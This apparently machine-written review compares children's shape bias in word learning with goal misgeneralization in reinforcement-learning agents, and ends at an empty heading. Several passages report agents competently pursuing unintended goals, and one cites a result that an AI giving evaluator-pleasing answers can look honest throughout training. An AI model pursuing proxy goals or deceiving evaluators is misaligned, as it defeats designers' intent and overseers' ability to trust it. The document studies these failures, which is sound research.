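# Children's shape bias in word learning and the features that define AI agents' goals

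## Why one example cannot settle what a word or a goal refers to

The shape bias is the tendency of young children to extend a new object name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, texture or size. Barbara Landau and her colleagues first demonstrated it in 1988 with two- and three-year-olds, as *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) recounts. It interests psychologists because children generalize from one example of a named object, even though that example leaves open what else the name covers. Engineers who train artificial agents by reward face a similar problem. Even when an agent has learned to reach one kind of object every time, they cannot tell from its success which feature of the object it will follow elsewhere.

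Suppose an adult holds up a yellow, U-shaped block and tells a child, "This is a dax." The child may later have to judge whether a yellow ball or a blue U-shaped block is also a dax. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find its way through mazes, rewarding it each time it reached a yellow diagonal line. They then tested it in mazes that held a yellow gem and a red line instead, and it usually went to the gem. Nothing in its training favoured either object, because every goal had been both yellow and a line.

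Repeating the example does not settle which goal is meant, because a thousand more yellow lines would fit "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well. Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification for cases where the training data and procedure leave several different solutions equally good. Something besides the data must then make the learner prefer one generalization over the others, and the general name for it is inductive bias.

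### Quine's rabbit and the novel noun task

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its best-known form. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, retells it. A translator meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" when other rabbits appear and when an owl does. The speaker agrees each time there is a rabbit and disagrees about the owl. A second translator, who has written "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", gets the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a rabbit's ear. "Rabbit time-slice" passes every test too.

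Quine held that there is no fact of the matter about which translation is right, which is a stronger claim than that words are hard to learn. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trace how John Macnamara brought Quine's story into developmental psychology in 1972, after which researchers assumed that words do have meanings a child can get right and looked for the biases that let children rule out most of the candidates. They proposed several, including the whole object bias, which leads a child to take a new word as naming an entire thing rather than a part of it. This rules out the rabbit's ear. The shape bias concerns which other whole things the word also covers.

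Quine thought that a child must sense that some things are more alike than others before it can start learning words. Otherwise, a dozen rewards for saying "red" in front of red things would make the child no more likely to say it of a thirteenth red thing than of a blue one.

Psychologists use the novel noun task to find out which resemblances count. A learner sees one object with an invented name and must say which other objects share the name. *Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* (Kenderla, Kim and Kibbe, 2023) describes a typical trial. The experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, the standard, and says "Look, this is a *toma*!" The experimenter then presents three test objects, one that matches the standard only in shape, one only in texture and one only in colour, and asks which of them is also a toma. Because both the object and the word are new, the child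 cannot answer from memory.

Many laboratories give the child only two choices. *Coordination of Caregiver Naming and Children's Exploration* reports a procedure in which the experimenter holds up an object and says "This is my bosa! Can you get your bosa?" The child then picks either an object with the same shape but a new material and colour, or one with the same material but a new shape and colour. The experimenter gives no feedback on these trials, because praising one answer would teach the preference the test is meant to measure.

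A test with only two choices cannot distinguish a child who guesses from one for whom both features matter, because both will pick the shape match about half the time. Kenderla and colleagues therefore added a distractor object. Guessers should choose it on about a third of trials, whereas children for whom both features matter should split their choices between the two matching objects and seldom choose the distractor. They also found that "shape" covers more than one feature, since an object's outline and its topology (here, whether it has a hole) competed in children's choices.

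The task is otherwise easy. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* notes that the standard version uses very simple objects and exact shape matches, so a child does not have to analyse an object into parts. The child does need to know that shape, rather than colour, size or texture, most probably determines what belongs to the category. The novel noun task is therefore a cue-conflict test, in which the learner chooses between, for example, an object with the right shape but the wrong colour and one with the right colour but the wrong shape. The choice shows which feature the learner follows.

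### Reward, policy and training distribution

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent receives observations and chooses actions according to a rule called its policy. In modern systems, a neural network with many adjustable parameters implements the policy. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The training distribution is the range of situations the agent is trained in.

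Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent that sees an image of an 8-by-8 maze and can move up, down, left or right. Reaching the goal object, such as a red cross, gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, so detours lower the total. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 200 steps, the episode ends. Each episode uses a new maze, so the agent must learn to navigate in general rather than memorize a route. Training lasts three million steps.

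The colour and shape of the goal never vary during training. If the agent then enters a maze with a black cross and a red ring, it is outside its training distribution, and, as Brown and Young note, the training objective does not constrain which of the two it approaches. Such agents still usually go somewhere in particular rather than wander at random.

### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues define it with two reward functions. The intended objective, R, is the reward the designers used in training, and the behavioural objective, R′, is the different reward the agent appears to optimize after the environment has changed. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if it collects little of R because it is capably collecting R′.

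"Appears to optimize" needs a test, and they supply one by comparing two accounts of the path τ that an agent takes. The first treats the agent as a goal-seeker and averages over the goals it might have:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

Here η_agt(R) is the prior probability of each reward function. The second account, p_dev(τ), averages in the same way over "devices", which are policies that don't optimize anything. If reward is low and the agent's paths are more probable on average under the goal-seeking account, the failure counts as a failure of goals.

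In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They provisionally count a system as capable if a little further tuning would make it do the task well. Their main example is an agent rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, which it trained to do alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a loss of competence rather than goal misgeneralization. Goal misgeneralization occurred when they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles, collecting one penalty after another.

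The remedy depends on whether a policy fails through incompetence or because it pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans ahead with two learned models, one that predicts what an action will lead to and one that scores the outcome. Better predictions would fix much incompetence, but if the scoring model is biased, they make the policy more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

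A wrong reward is a separate fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it goal misspecification, meaning that the training objective fails to capture what the designers intended. An engineer who wanted an agent to collect lines but rewarded it for anything yellow would have made this mistake, and an agent that chased yellow gems would be doing what the reward encouraged. Both faults can occur in one system. In the yellow-line maze, the reward was correct wherever the designers applied it. Whether going to the gem is an error depends on what the designers intended, and Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines.

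Shah and colleagues state that their definition needs neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. The same is true of the goal feature, which determines what an agent pursues when features that went together in training are separated. A cue-conflict test identifies this feature from behaviour alone. Brown and Young place a trained agent in 100 mazes for each pair of objects and count how often it reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither.

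Such counts need to be read alongside a measure of competence. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that a trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. They also made one object invisible and found that agents still stepped on it about 20 per cent of the time on their way to the other. Choosing an object in 80 per cent of mazes was therefore the strongest preference the test could detect. When an agent chooses both objects equally often, a short path suggests that it responds to both features, and a long path suggests that it is moving more or less at random. The distractor object in the children's task also serves as a check on competence.

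### How prior odds settle an ambiguous case

Bayes' rule gives the argument an exact form. Joshua Tenenbaum's account of concept learning, which *A Bird's-Eye View of Naming Game Dynamics* (2020) sets out, starts from a space of hypotheses about what a word covers. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, and a likelihood function scores it by how well it accounts for the examples. For two hypotheses the rule reduces to a product of ratios:

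P(colour | data) / P(shape | data) = [P(colour) / P(shape)] × [P(data | colour) / P(data | shape)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the first bracket is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio. If "yellow things" and "lines" predict every training reward equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds no matter how long training goes on.

Suppose a learner starts with odds of 3:1 that the goal is defined by colour rather than shape. A reward at a yellow line fits both hypotheses, so the odds stay at 3:1 even after a million such rewards. In the next episode there is a red line and a yellow gem, and the reward comes at the line. If the learner allows a one-in-ten chance that any single reward is misleading, this outcome has probability 0.9 under "shape" and 0.1 under "colour", so it is nine times likelier under shape. The odds become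 3:9, or 1:3, and the probability of colour drops from 75 to 25 per cent. A learner with prior odds of 99:1 would be at 11:1 after the same episode and would need two more like it before shape became the likelier hypothesis.

A feature prior is a built-in or learned inductive bias toward treating one kind of feature, such as shape, as the one that matters. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* traces the learned kind to the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who described "overhypotheses" that hold across many categories and so limit the hypotheses worth considering for a new one. Kemp and colleagues turned this idea into a hierarchical Bayesian model in 2007. In such a model, a child who learns what "ball" and "cup" cover also gathers evidence about which kind of feature names generally go with, and that evidence shapes the prior for a new word such as "dax."

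The formula is an idealization for agents, because a neural network does not store odds. One problem is that chance affects what a network learns. Shah and colleagues note that the solution a network reaches depends on random effects, such as its initial parameters, as well as on its inductive biases. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the random seed alone could change an agent's preference. Prior odds of 3:1 for colour are therefore easiest to read as meaning that three in four training runs end in a preference for colour.

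Training may also leave available evidence unused. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it; it could also pick up shields for protection. Training episodes were so short that monsters were nearly always around. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples as a result, even though it had been rewarded in training for apples and never for shields. An ideal Bayesian learner would have told the two goals apart, but the training algorithm responded to performance, and a policy that always favoured shields performed well enough in short episodes.

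*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of the same form for systems that learn to answer questions. No training strategy that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect, because a system that gives whatever answers its evaluators would accept can behave identically to an honest one throughout training. The theorem leaves open that a suitable prior could make the honest solution much more likely than the other.

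### Where the parallel is loose

A child who hears "dax" tries to work out what the speaker means. *How young children integrate information sources to infer the meaning of words* describes this as inference about the speaker's intentions. For example, children expect people to use new words for unfamiliar objects and to talk about things that are relevant or new in the context. *Pragmatics and Social Cognition in Learning and Remembering Words* lists other cues that affect which meaning a learner chooses, including the speaker's gaze and visual perspective. The maze agent has no speaker to interpret. Reward changes its parameters, and the designer's intention affects it only through which episodes are rewarded.

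The outcomes also differ. A child who picks the red line as another dax has classified it and may not want to have it, whereas the agent chooses the line by going to it. Some researchers do model word learning with reward. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* starts from Quine's rabbit and treats matching words to objects as a reinforcement problem. This makes the learning rule similar to the agent's, but the model still learns a link between a word and a thing.

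Children and agents also differ in experience. A two-year-old in the laboratory already knows many object names, while a typical maze agent starts from random parameters and sees millions of frames of one kind of goal. If the child chooses by shape and the agent by colour, the difference could come from their histories, from how their eyes or input channels encode colour, or from how visible the test objects were. Any learner that generalizes at all must have some preference, so the fact that both have one is not evidence of a common mechanism.

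Experiments that change the learner's history would be more informative. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* summarizes one by Smith and colleagues, who taught 17-month-olds names for categories defined by shape and then tested them on objects they had never seen. A similar experiment could train agents on many goals identified by shape alone, then give them cue-conflict tests with new shapes and new colours. It would need a comparison group trained for just as long but without that regularity, test objects that are equally easy to see, a separate measure of competence, and enough random seeds to estimate how much the results vary by chance. If the shape-trained agents then followed shape among unfamiliar objects and the comparison group did not, the shape-trained agents would have acquired a feature prior from experience, as the children did. If they only recognized the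 goals they had trained on, the resemblance to word learning would be superficial.

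## When the shape bias appears in children and how strong it is

In their 1988 experiment, Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones tested adults as well as two- and three-year-olds, according to a grant summary on Grantome. A researcher showed each participant a roughly U-shaped wooden object, called it a dax, and then brought out seven other toys. According to Scientific American, some had the same shape but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. The researcher held up the toys one by one and asked "Is this a dax?", or sometimes held up two and asked which was a dax.

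As a control, the researchers also ran a version without a name, in which they asked which objects were alike or went together. If children simply find shape the most noticeable thing about an object, they should choose by shape whether or not they have heard a name.

Children chose by shape mainly when the object was given a name, and were much less systematic without one. A textbook figure from Macmillan shows that children most often accepted the same-shaped toys as daxes, even when the size or surface texture had changed. Adults also extended the name by shape, and the tendency grew stronger with age. In *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of this research and concede that the early samples were too small by today's standards, but they consider the effect robust because so many later experiments have found it.

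Asking children for an object of the same kind brings out the shape bias about as strongly as naming does, which matters for the dispute over what causes the bias. In *How Specific Is the Shape Bias?*, Diesendruck and Bloom (2003) gave Hebrew-speaking children four sets of new objects. Each set had a target object and three others, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in material. Guessing would produce an average of 1.33 shape matches out of four. Three-year-olds chose the shape match 3.1 times when they had heard a name for the target and 3.2 times when asked for an object "of the same kind". When asked which object "goes with" the target, they chose it 1.9 times, which was not reliably above chance. Two-year-olds showed the same pattern.

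### From the first nouns to a reliable bias

At about 17 months, most children choose with no consistent pattern in the novel noun task. A preference for shape usually becomes reliable once a child can say between 50 and 150 object names. Researchers generally count these names with a checklist on which parents tick the words they have heard their child say.

In *Shape and the first hundred nouns* (2004), Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith tracked the development of the shape bias in eight children, who were 17 months old on average and said fewer than 25 nouns at the start. The children did a novel noun task in the laboratory every three weeks, while their parents recorded the words they used at home. As their noun vocabularies grew, the children chose by shape more often. This increase coincided with faster learning of new nouns outside the laboratory.

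Because each child was compared with himself or herself, differences between children cannot explain the rise. But eight children is a very small group, and the correlation does not show whether learning nouns strengthens attention to shape or the reverse. Training studies, such as the one by Smith and colleagues with 17-month-olds, test this.

The children were also getting older as their vocabularies grew. Yee, Jones and Smith separated age from vocabulary in *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias*, which tested 55 children aged 18 to 24 months. The number of nouns a child said predicted how often the child chose by shape, and adding age did not improve the prediction. But noun counts accounted for only 19 per cent of the variation between children, so any threshold, such as 100 nouns, is a rough guide at best. Some of the unexplained variation may come from inaccurate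 parent checklists. In a second group, one child whose parent reported 205 nouns never reliably picked out even realistic toys by name.

### Recognizing the shape of a familiar thing

Yee, Jones and Smith suspected that children must learn to recognize the shape that things with the same name share before they can develop a shape bias. A child can hardly discover that names go with shape without seeing that the things called "chair" have a shape in common. That shape is hard to see because a kitchen chair and an overstuffed armchair differ in nearly every detail.

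To test this, they built "shape caricatures", grey Styrofoam models of familiar things such as a hammer, an ice cream or an aeroplane. Each was made of two to four simple blocks in the right arrangement, with no surface detail. The experimenter put three models in front of the child and asked for one by name. The same children also did a novel noun task with three choices per trial, and the researchers counted five correct answers out of eight as a pass on either task.

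Between 70 and 92 per cent of children who passed the novel noun task had also mastered the caricatures, depending on vocabulary size. But among children with the smallest vocabularies, only a third of those who recognized the caricatures also chose by shape in the novel noun task, compared with three quarters of those with the largest.

The researchers then followed ten more children from 18 months, testing them every three weeks for up to nine sessions. The children's average noun vocabulary grew from 52 to 213, and their choice of the shape match rose from 50 to 69 per cent of trials. Guessing would give 33 per cent. On average, the children passed the caricature task at session 4.8 and the novel noun task at session 6.2, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. Only one child passed the tasks in the opposite order.

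The sequence fits the idea that recognizing abstract shapes prepares children for the shape bias. It also shows that this recognition is not enough, because some children developed the bias only months later. But children may also have succeeded at the caricature task first because all the caricatures were grey, so they didn't have to ignore a tempting colour or texture as they did in the novel noun task. The caricature task did require more memory, however, since children had to recall what a hammer looks like, while in the novel noun task the named object stayed in view.

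### Late talkers and autistic children

If the bias grows with vocabulary, it should be weaker in late talkers, children whose vocabulary lags well behind their age group but who show no cognitive or neurological deficit. According to Sims, Schilling and Colunga (2013), in *Beyond modeling abstractions*, a two-year-old in the bottom tenth for vocabulary may say about 10 words, and one in the top tenth well over 300.

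Some experiments have found only a weak shape bias in late talkers, and a few of these children prefer texture. But Kucker and colleagues also describe a study in which late talkers showed a robust shape bias for solid objects. *Late Talkers can generalise trained labels by object shape similarities* (Zuniga-Montanez and Krott, 2024) found that late talkers extended names they had practised to other things of the same shape, but did not do so with unfamiliar names. They had learned what the practised words covered, but not a general rule about names.

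*Investigating the shape bias in typically developing children* (Potrzeba, Fein and Naigles, 2015) is the largest study of autistic children among these works. It compared 32 autistic children with 35 typically developing children, whose language was at a similar level when the study began. The researchers showed the children pairs of objects on a screen and measured where they looked, instead of asking them to point. One object matched an earlier one in shape and the other matched it in colour. A child showed a shape bias by looking longer at the shape match after hearing a name than without hearing one.

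Typically developing children showed the shape bias from the first visit, at about 20 months, when naming raised the share of time they spent on the shape match from 49 to 55 per cent. The autistic children as a group did not show it at any of six visits, the last at about 54 months. Yet 13 of the 32 showed it on more than half of their visits, and those with larger vocabularies tended to show it more strongly. However, two of the 13 did not speak, and five highly verbal children showed the bias on fewer than half of their visits.

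### The size of the effect across 71 papers

Estimates of the bias's strength vary widely between experiments of this kind. Samah Abdelrahim and Michael Frank therefore combined the published evidence in a meta-analysis, *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*. They screened 170 papers and kept the 71 that reported an experiment with children aged five or younger in which the child extended a word and shape competed with some other property. Most papers covered several age groups or sets of objects, so the meta-analysis included 486 effect sizes, the great majority from English-speaking children.

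An effect size puts results from different tasks on a common scale. The one used here, Cohen's d, divides a difference by the amount by which individual scores typically vary. For a task in which the child must choose one object, it is

d = (average shape choices − shape choices expected by chance) / standard deviation

A d of 0 means that children chose by shape no more often than they would by guessing. In Diesendruck and Bloom's naming condition, three-year-olds made an average of 3.1 shape choices, compared with 1.33 expected by chance. The standard deviation was 1.1, so d was about 1.6.

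The pooled effect was far smaller, at d = 0.55, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.74. If children's scores follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means about 71 per cent of them score above chance. Leaving out the tests that used non-solid substances, for which no theory predicts a strong shape bias, raised the estimate only to 0.60.

Results varied widely around the average. Heterogeneity (I²), the share of the variation among results that exceeds what chance differences between samples would produce, was 0.95. Nearly all the spread therefore reflects real differences in who took part, what objects they saw or how the experimenter tested them. Most of it lay between papers, where the standard deviation of the underlying effects was about 0.7, larger than the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, children in roughly one paper in five would not favour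 shape at all. The narrow confidence interval shows how precisely the average is known, but it is little help in predicting the result of the next experiment.

There were also signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish positive results more readily than null ones. Smaller studies reported larger effects, as would be expected if small studies with weak or null results went unpublished. The meta-analysis left out unpublished theses and dissertations, so it could not use them to correct for this bias. The true average may therefore be lower than 0.55. Abdelrahim and Frank are cautious about this, since small studies may also differ from large ones in their procedures, which would produce the same pattern.

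### Why the age trend looks flat

Abdelrahim and Frank compared a model in which the shape bias stayed constant with age against three in which it changed linearly, logarithmically or quadratically. Across ages from 14 to 80 months, none of the three fitted meaningfully better than the constant model. This seems to contradict the studies in which the bias grew as children got older.

The two methods compare different things, which explains much of the contradiction. In the longitudinal studies, the same children did much the same task every few weeks. The meta-analysis compares 18-month-olds in one laboratory with four-year-olds in another, who saw different objects and answered different questions. These differences in procedure could easily hide a moderate age trend. Researchers also tend to make tasks easier for younger children, which would hide improvement with age. *Estimating age‐related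 change in infants' linguistic and cognitive development* (Cao, Lewis and colleagues, 2025), which covers 25 phenomena, notes that this is a general difficulty in combining infant studies.

Also, only about 12 per cent of the data came from children under two, although in the longitudinal studies most of the growth in the shape bias occurs between 17 and 24 months. Vocabulary would have been a better predictor to test than age, but too few papers reported it. After the age of three, the bias keeps growing in some experiments and declines in others as children learn to use additional clues, so the two trends may partly cancel out in the average.

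The longitudinal evidence also has weaknesses, because its samples are tiny and a child who takes the same test nine times may improve through practice. Still, it is the better evidence on whether the bias emerges late in the second year, because it follows the same children and keeps most of the procedure the same. The flat trend is a good reason to doubt that the bias keeps strengthening steadily through the preschool years.

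### How the test changes the answer

Kucker and colleagues describe several small changes in procedure that alter children's choices. When an experimenter asks "Is this a dax?" about one object at a time, children often accept both shape matches and material matches, at least for objects that can be squashed or bent. When children of the same age and vocabulary must choose between the two, they favour shape. Children attend more to shape after a warm-up game with rubber ducks, and more to material after one with balls of modelling dough. Sixteen-month-olds in a highchair, where they are used to handling messy food, chose by material more often than those at an ordinary table.

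The strength of the bias also depends on the test objects. According to *It's taking shape*, the bias is stronger when an object matches the named one in both shape and a second feature. In three-year-olds, it is weaker when the competing object shares two features other than shape with the named one.

In *The Absence of a Shape Bias in Children's Word Learning* (2005), Cimpian and Markman argued that the method used in some of the best-known studies had produced their findings of a shape bias. These studies taught children a new name for a familiar thing, such as a carrot, and then asked them to choose between something of the same shape, such as a nail, and something of the same category, such as a potato. Children often picked the nail. Cimpian and Markman suspected that the children thought neither answer was right but had to give one.

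The first experiment used pictures and a puppet who spoke "frog language". Children aged three to five chose the shape match 71 per cent of the time when the objects had simple shapes and appeared on their own, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the objects were more complex or appeared in a natural scene, the figure fell to between 46 and 54 per cent. Later experiments did not replicate the effect of complexity.

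The second experiment added a blank card, which children could choose if the puppet's object was not in any of the pictures. Children chose the shape match 25 to 38.5 per cent of the time, where chance was 33 per cent, so the bias had disappeared. They were not choosing the card simply because they liked it. In practice trials with ordinary English words, they chose it 92 per cent of the time when the right object was missing and never when it was present.

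In a further comparison, children could choose a picture of the same everyday kind of thing in a different shape, a shape match, or a blank card. They picked the same kind of thing on 49 per cent of trials and the shape match on only 19 per cent. When the category match was more distantly related, as a potato is to a carrot, they picked the blank card on 59 per cent of trials. Cimpian and Markman concluded that children expect a name to refer to a kind of thing, and that shape helps them find members of that kind.

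The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that preschoolers will call any two things of the same shape by the same name. They are weaker evidence about the standard novel noun task, because the children already knew what carrots and nails were and had good reason to keep them apart. A child who sees a dax for the first time has no such knowledge to weigh against its shape. Forced choice cannot explain all of the 1988 result either, since children who were asked about one toy at a time could reject them all. Kucker and colleagues reconcile the findings by treating the bias as a child's first guess about a new category. As children learn more about cups or pickles than their shape, they rely on shape less when deciding what the word covers.

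## How learning names trains children to attend to shape

Noun vocabulary and attention to shape grow together in young children. In *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002) proposed that each strengthens the other. To test this, they taught invented names to children too young to have a shape bias, then observed how the children applied names they had never heard.

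### From single names to a rule about names

Their account has four steps. First, a child links names to particular things, such as "ball" to one ball and "cup" to one cup. Second, after meeting several balls, the child learns that balls are round. This first-order generalization, a rule about one category, lets the child recognize a ball it has never seen.

Once children have learned several categories in this way, they can notice that things with the same name generally have the same shape. This is a second-order generalization (Goodman called it an "overhypothesis"), a rule about categories in general drawn from several particular ones. It applies even to new words. In the last step, the rule speeds up learning, because a child who expects names to go with shape can guess from a single example what else a new name covers.

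The rule mostly fits the words children meet, as it must to be worth learning. Adults judge that the first 300 or so nouns children learn tend to name categories whose members have similar shapes. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a child must already perceive shape as a separate property before this learning can start. In some computer simulations, learning categories was enough to separate one property from another.

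### Four invented names in seven weeks

The first experiment involved sixteen 17-month-olds, eight of whom received training. Once a week for seven weeks, each trained child came to the laboratory and played with a parent and the experimenter, spending five minutes on each of four pairs of objects, called wifs, zups, daxes and lugs. The two zups had the same shape but differed in size, colour and texture. The experimenter named each object at least ten times, with remarks such as "Let's put the zups in the wagon." Halfway through, the experimenter brought out an object of a different shape that matched one zup in colour and the other in texture, said "Oh, that's not a zup," and put it away. This was meant to make the zups' shared shape more noticeable.

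In the eighth week, the experimenter held up a familiar zup and asked the child to get another from three new objects, one matching it in shape, one in colour and one in texture. Trained children chose the shape match 88 per cent of the time. Untrained children chose it 36 per cent of the time, close to the 33 per cent expected by chance.

The test a week later used new names, such as "teema" and "gazzer", and objects with shapes, colours and textures that had not appeared in training. Trained children still chose by shape 70 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for untrained children. Training with four names and eight objects had changed how the children interpreted unfamiliar words. This is the more important result, because they could not have achieved it by remembering what a zup looks like.

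The training also seemed to affect what the children learned at home. Parents filled in a vocabulary checklist at the start and again in the eighth week. Between the two, trained children gained an average of 41.4 object names and untrained children 13.8. Judging by the percentage increases in the paper, both groups started with fewer than 20 object names. The groups did not differ in how many other words they learned, so the gap in object names was not just a result of the trained children being more talkative or more advanced in language generally.

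Another possible explanation is that the parents of trained children, who had watched an experimenter teach object names every week, taught their children more names at home.

### Why both names and consistent shapes matter

A second experiment addressed this possibility and tested which parts of the training were necessary. Twenty-four more 17-month-olds, in three groups of eight, attended six weekly sessions instead of seven. One group received the original training. A no-name group played with the same pairs of objects, but the experimenter said only things like "here is one, here is another". A mixed-category group heard as many names as the children in the original training, but the experimenters paired the eight objects differently, so that two names went with a colour and two with a texture.

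All the groups then took the same two tests, one with familiar objects and one with new objects and names. The table shows how often children chose by the feature that had defined the category in training on the first test, and how often they chose by shape on the second.

| Group | Familiar objects | New objects and names |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 66% | 65% |
| No names | 62% | 32% |
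| Mixed categories | 67% | 34% |
| Chance | 33% | 33% |

The three groups learned their training categories about equally well, so poor learning cannot explain why two of them chose at random when everything was new. Children in the no-name group had learned to attend to the shapes of the training objects. When they first heard names for those objects, during the test, they extended the names by shape, but they did not do this for a new object with a new name. Children in the mixed-category group had learned four names, but no single feature defined all four categories. To form the general rule, children needed both names and a single feature that defined every named category.

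By the fifth session, children in the original training group knew more object names than those in the mixed-category group, and by the seventh they also knew more than those in the no-name group. The comparison with the mixed-category group is good evidence against parents being responsible for the difference, since those parents had also watched an experimenter name objects every week. The comparison with the no-name group is weaker evidence, because its parents had seen no naming to imitate.

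These effects are large, but the groups were very small. Each percentage for new names comes from eight children making eight choices each. Calculated from the paper's test statistic, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 70 per cent figure is about 54 to 86 per cent. The paper prints the same statistic for the 65 per cent in the second experiment, so one of the two may be a misprint. The two experiments gave similar results, which adds some support, but the same laboratory ran both with the same training objects. A review by Kucker and colleagues, including Smith, cites two other training studies that also found faster noun learning outside the laboratory.

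The training categories were also unusually simple. Two zups shared only their shape, whereas real cups also share a use and often a material. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that such clear examples may have sped up the learning. They tested the children within two weeks of the last session, so the experiments do not show how long the early bias would have lasted in children whose ordinary vocabulary did not support it.

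### Training children to attend to function

If the learning process is as general as Smith and colleagues believe, it should work for features other than shape. In *Beyond the Shape of Things*, Zuniga-Montanez, Kita and colleagues (2021) used nearly the same procedure to teach children to name objects by function, or what they can be used for. Adults tend to put function ahead of shape when they know what an object is for, but young children usually don't.

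Twelve 17-month-olds learned the names "kiv", "pisk", "dax" and "zav" over seven weekly sessions. The two kivs differed in shape and colour, but both could cut modelling dough. Pisks made a noise when shaken, daxes picked up flowers with magnets, and zavs pressed a pattern into dough. The experimenter named each object and demonstrated what it did. She or he then tried to cut dough with a third object and explained that it was not a kiv because it couldn't cut. Twelve other infants played with the same objects for as long, but didn't hear the names or see the demonstrations.

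In the final test, the experimenter named a new object and showed what it did, then silently showed whether each of three other objects could do the same. Trained infants chose the object with the same function 57.7 per cent of the time. The control group did so 40.0 per cent of the time, which was not reliably above chance. The trained infants did as well with new names as with the ones they had practised, so they had learned a second-order rule that children would not normally follow until years later.

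This experiment is good evidence that experience can determine which feature children treat as the basis for a name. It is weaker evidence about the role of naming, because the control group received neither the names nor the demonstrations. Seven weeks of demonstrations without names might have been enough to make infants watch what objects do. The experiment lacked a no-name group like the one in the 2002 study to rule this out.

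Unlike the shape training, the function training did not speed up vocabulary growth. The trained infants' average vocabulary grew from 56 words to 136 and the control group's from 45 to 104, but the difference in growth was not statistically reliable. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues note that their control group had begun to favour shape without any training, while the untrained children in 2002 showed no preference. Everyday things with the same shape, such as spoons, usually have the same function too, so a child who follows either may learn names equally fast.

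Some features are harder to teach than others. Larissa Samuelson, one of the researchers on the 2002 study, tried to teach one group of young children a shape bias and another a material bias. Only the first group learned its bias. Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues suggest that infants learn only biases that their wider experience strongly supports, and that few of the names they know depend on what a thing is made of. The material group may also just have needed more training.

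Zuniga-Montanez and colleagues conclude that children left to themselves begin with shape because it is easier to perceive than function. A child can see an object's shape whenever the object is in view, but can see its function only while someone is using it. Another possible explanation is that function is too complicated for infants to understand, since it involves someone using an object to bring about an effect. The training result counts against this, because 19-month-olds managed to understand function.

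### How a second example can shift attention from shape

Children's choices can also change within a minute, without any training, if they see two objects with the same name instead of a single object. Lagarrigue and Thibaut (2025), in *Relation between dimensional distinctiveness and comparison format*, showed pictures of unfamiliar grey objects to 300 preschoolers aged three to six. The objects differed in shape and surface texture. Some children saw a single object called a "dajo". Others saw two dajos with the same texture but different shapes. All the children then chose another dajo from two pictures, one with a matching shape and one with a matching texture.

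Children chose the texture match 20 per cent of the time after one example and 61 per cent of the time after two. The two example dajos had different shapes, which is direct evidence that dajos need not share a shape, and many children used that evidence.

Children made much less use of evidence from a contrasting object. A third group saw one dajo, then an object with the same shape but a different texture, and heard that the second object was "not a dajo". This also implies that having the right shape is not enough, yet these children chose by texture only 25 per cent of the time, about the same as those who had seen a single example.

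A second experiment with 240 children showed that the effect of a second example depends on how easily children can tell the features apart. Every child saw two objects with the same name, the same texture and different shapes, but the researchers varied how distinct the shapes and textures were. When the textures were distinct, children chose by texture more than 70 per cent of the time, whether or not the shapes were distinct. When the textures were hard to tell apart and the shapes were distinct, texture choices fell to 26 per cent, and most children chose by shape even though the two examples had different shapes.

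Salience is how readily a learner picks up a feature, regardless of how well it predicts the right answer. It mattered here even though children could evidently match textures, which they often failed to use when a distinct shape competed. In a control test, where the alternative matched in neither shape nor texture, other preschoolers found the matching texture at least 81 per cent of the time, even when the textures were hard to tell apart.

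This kind of comparison changes what children think one word covers. Lagarrigue and Thibaut did not test whether children who had learned several names for objects that shared a texture would then extend a new name by texture after seeing a single example. Extending it that way would have been evidence of a second-order generalization like the one the trained infants made.

### A Bayesian model of learning at two levels

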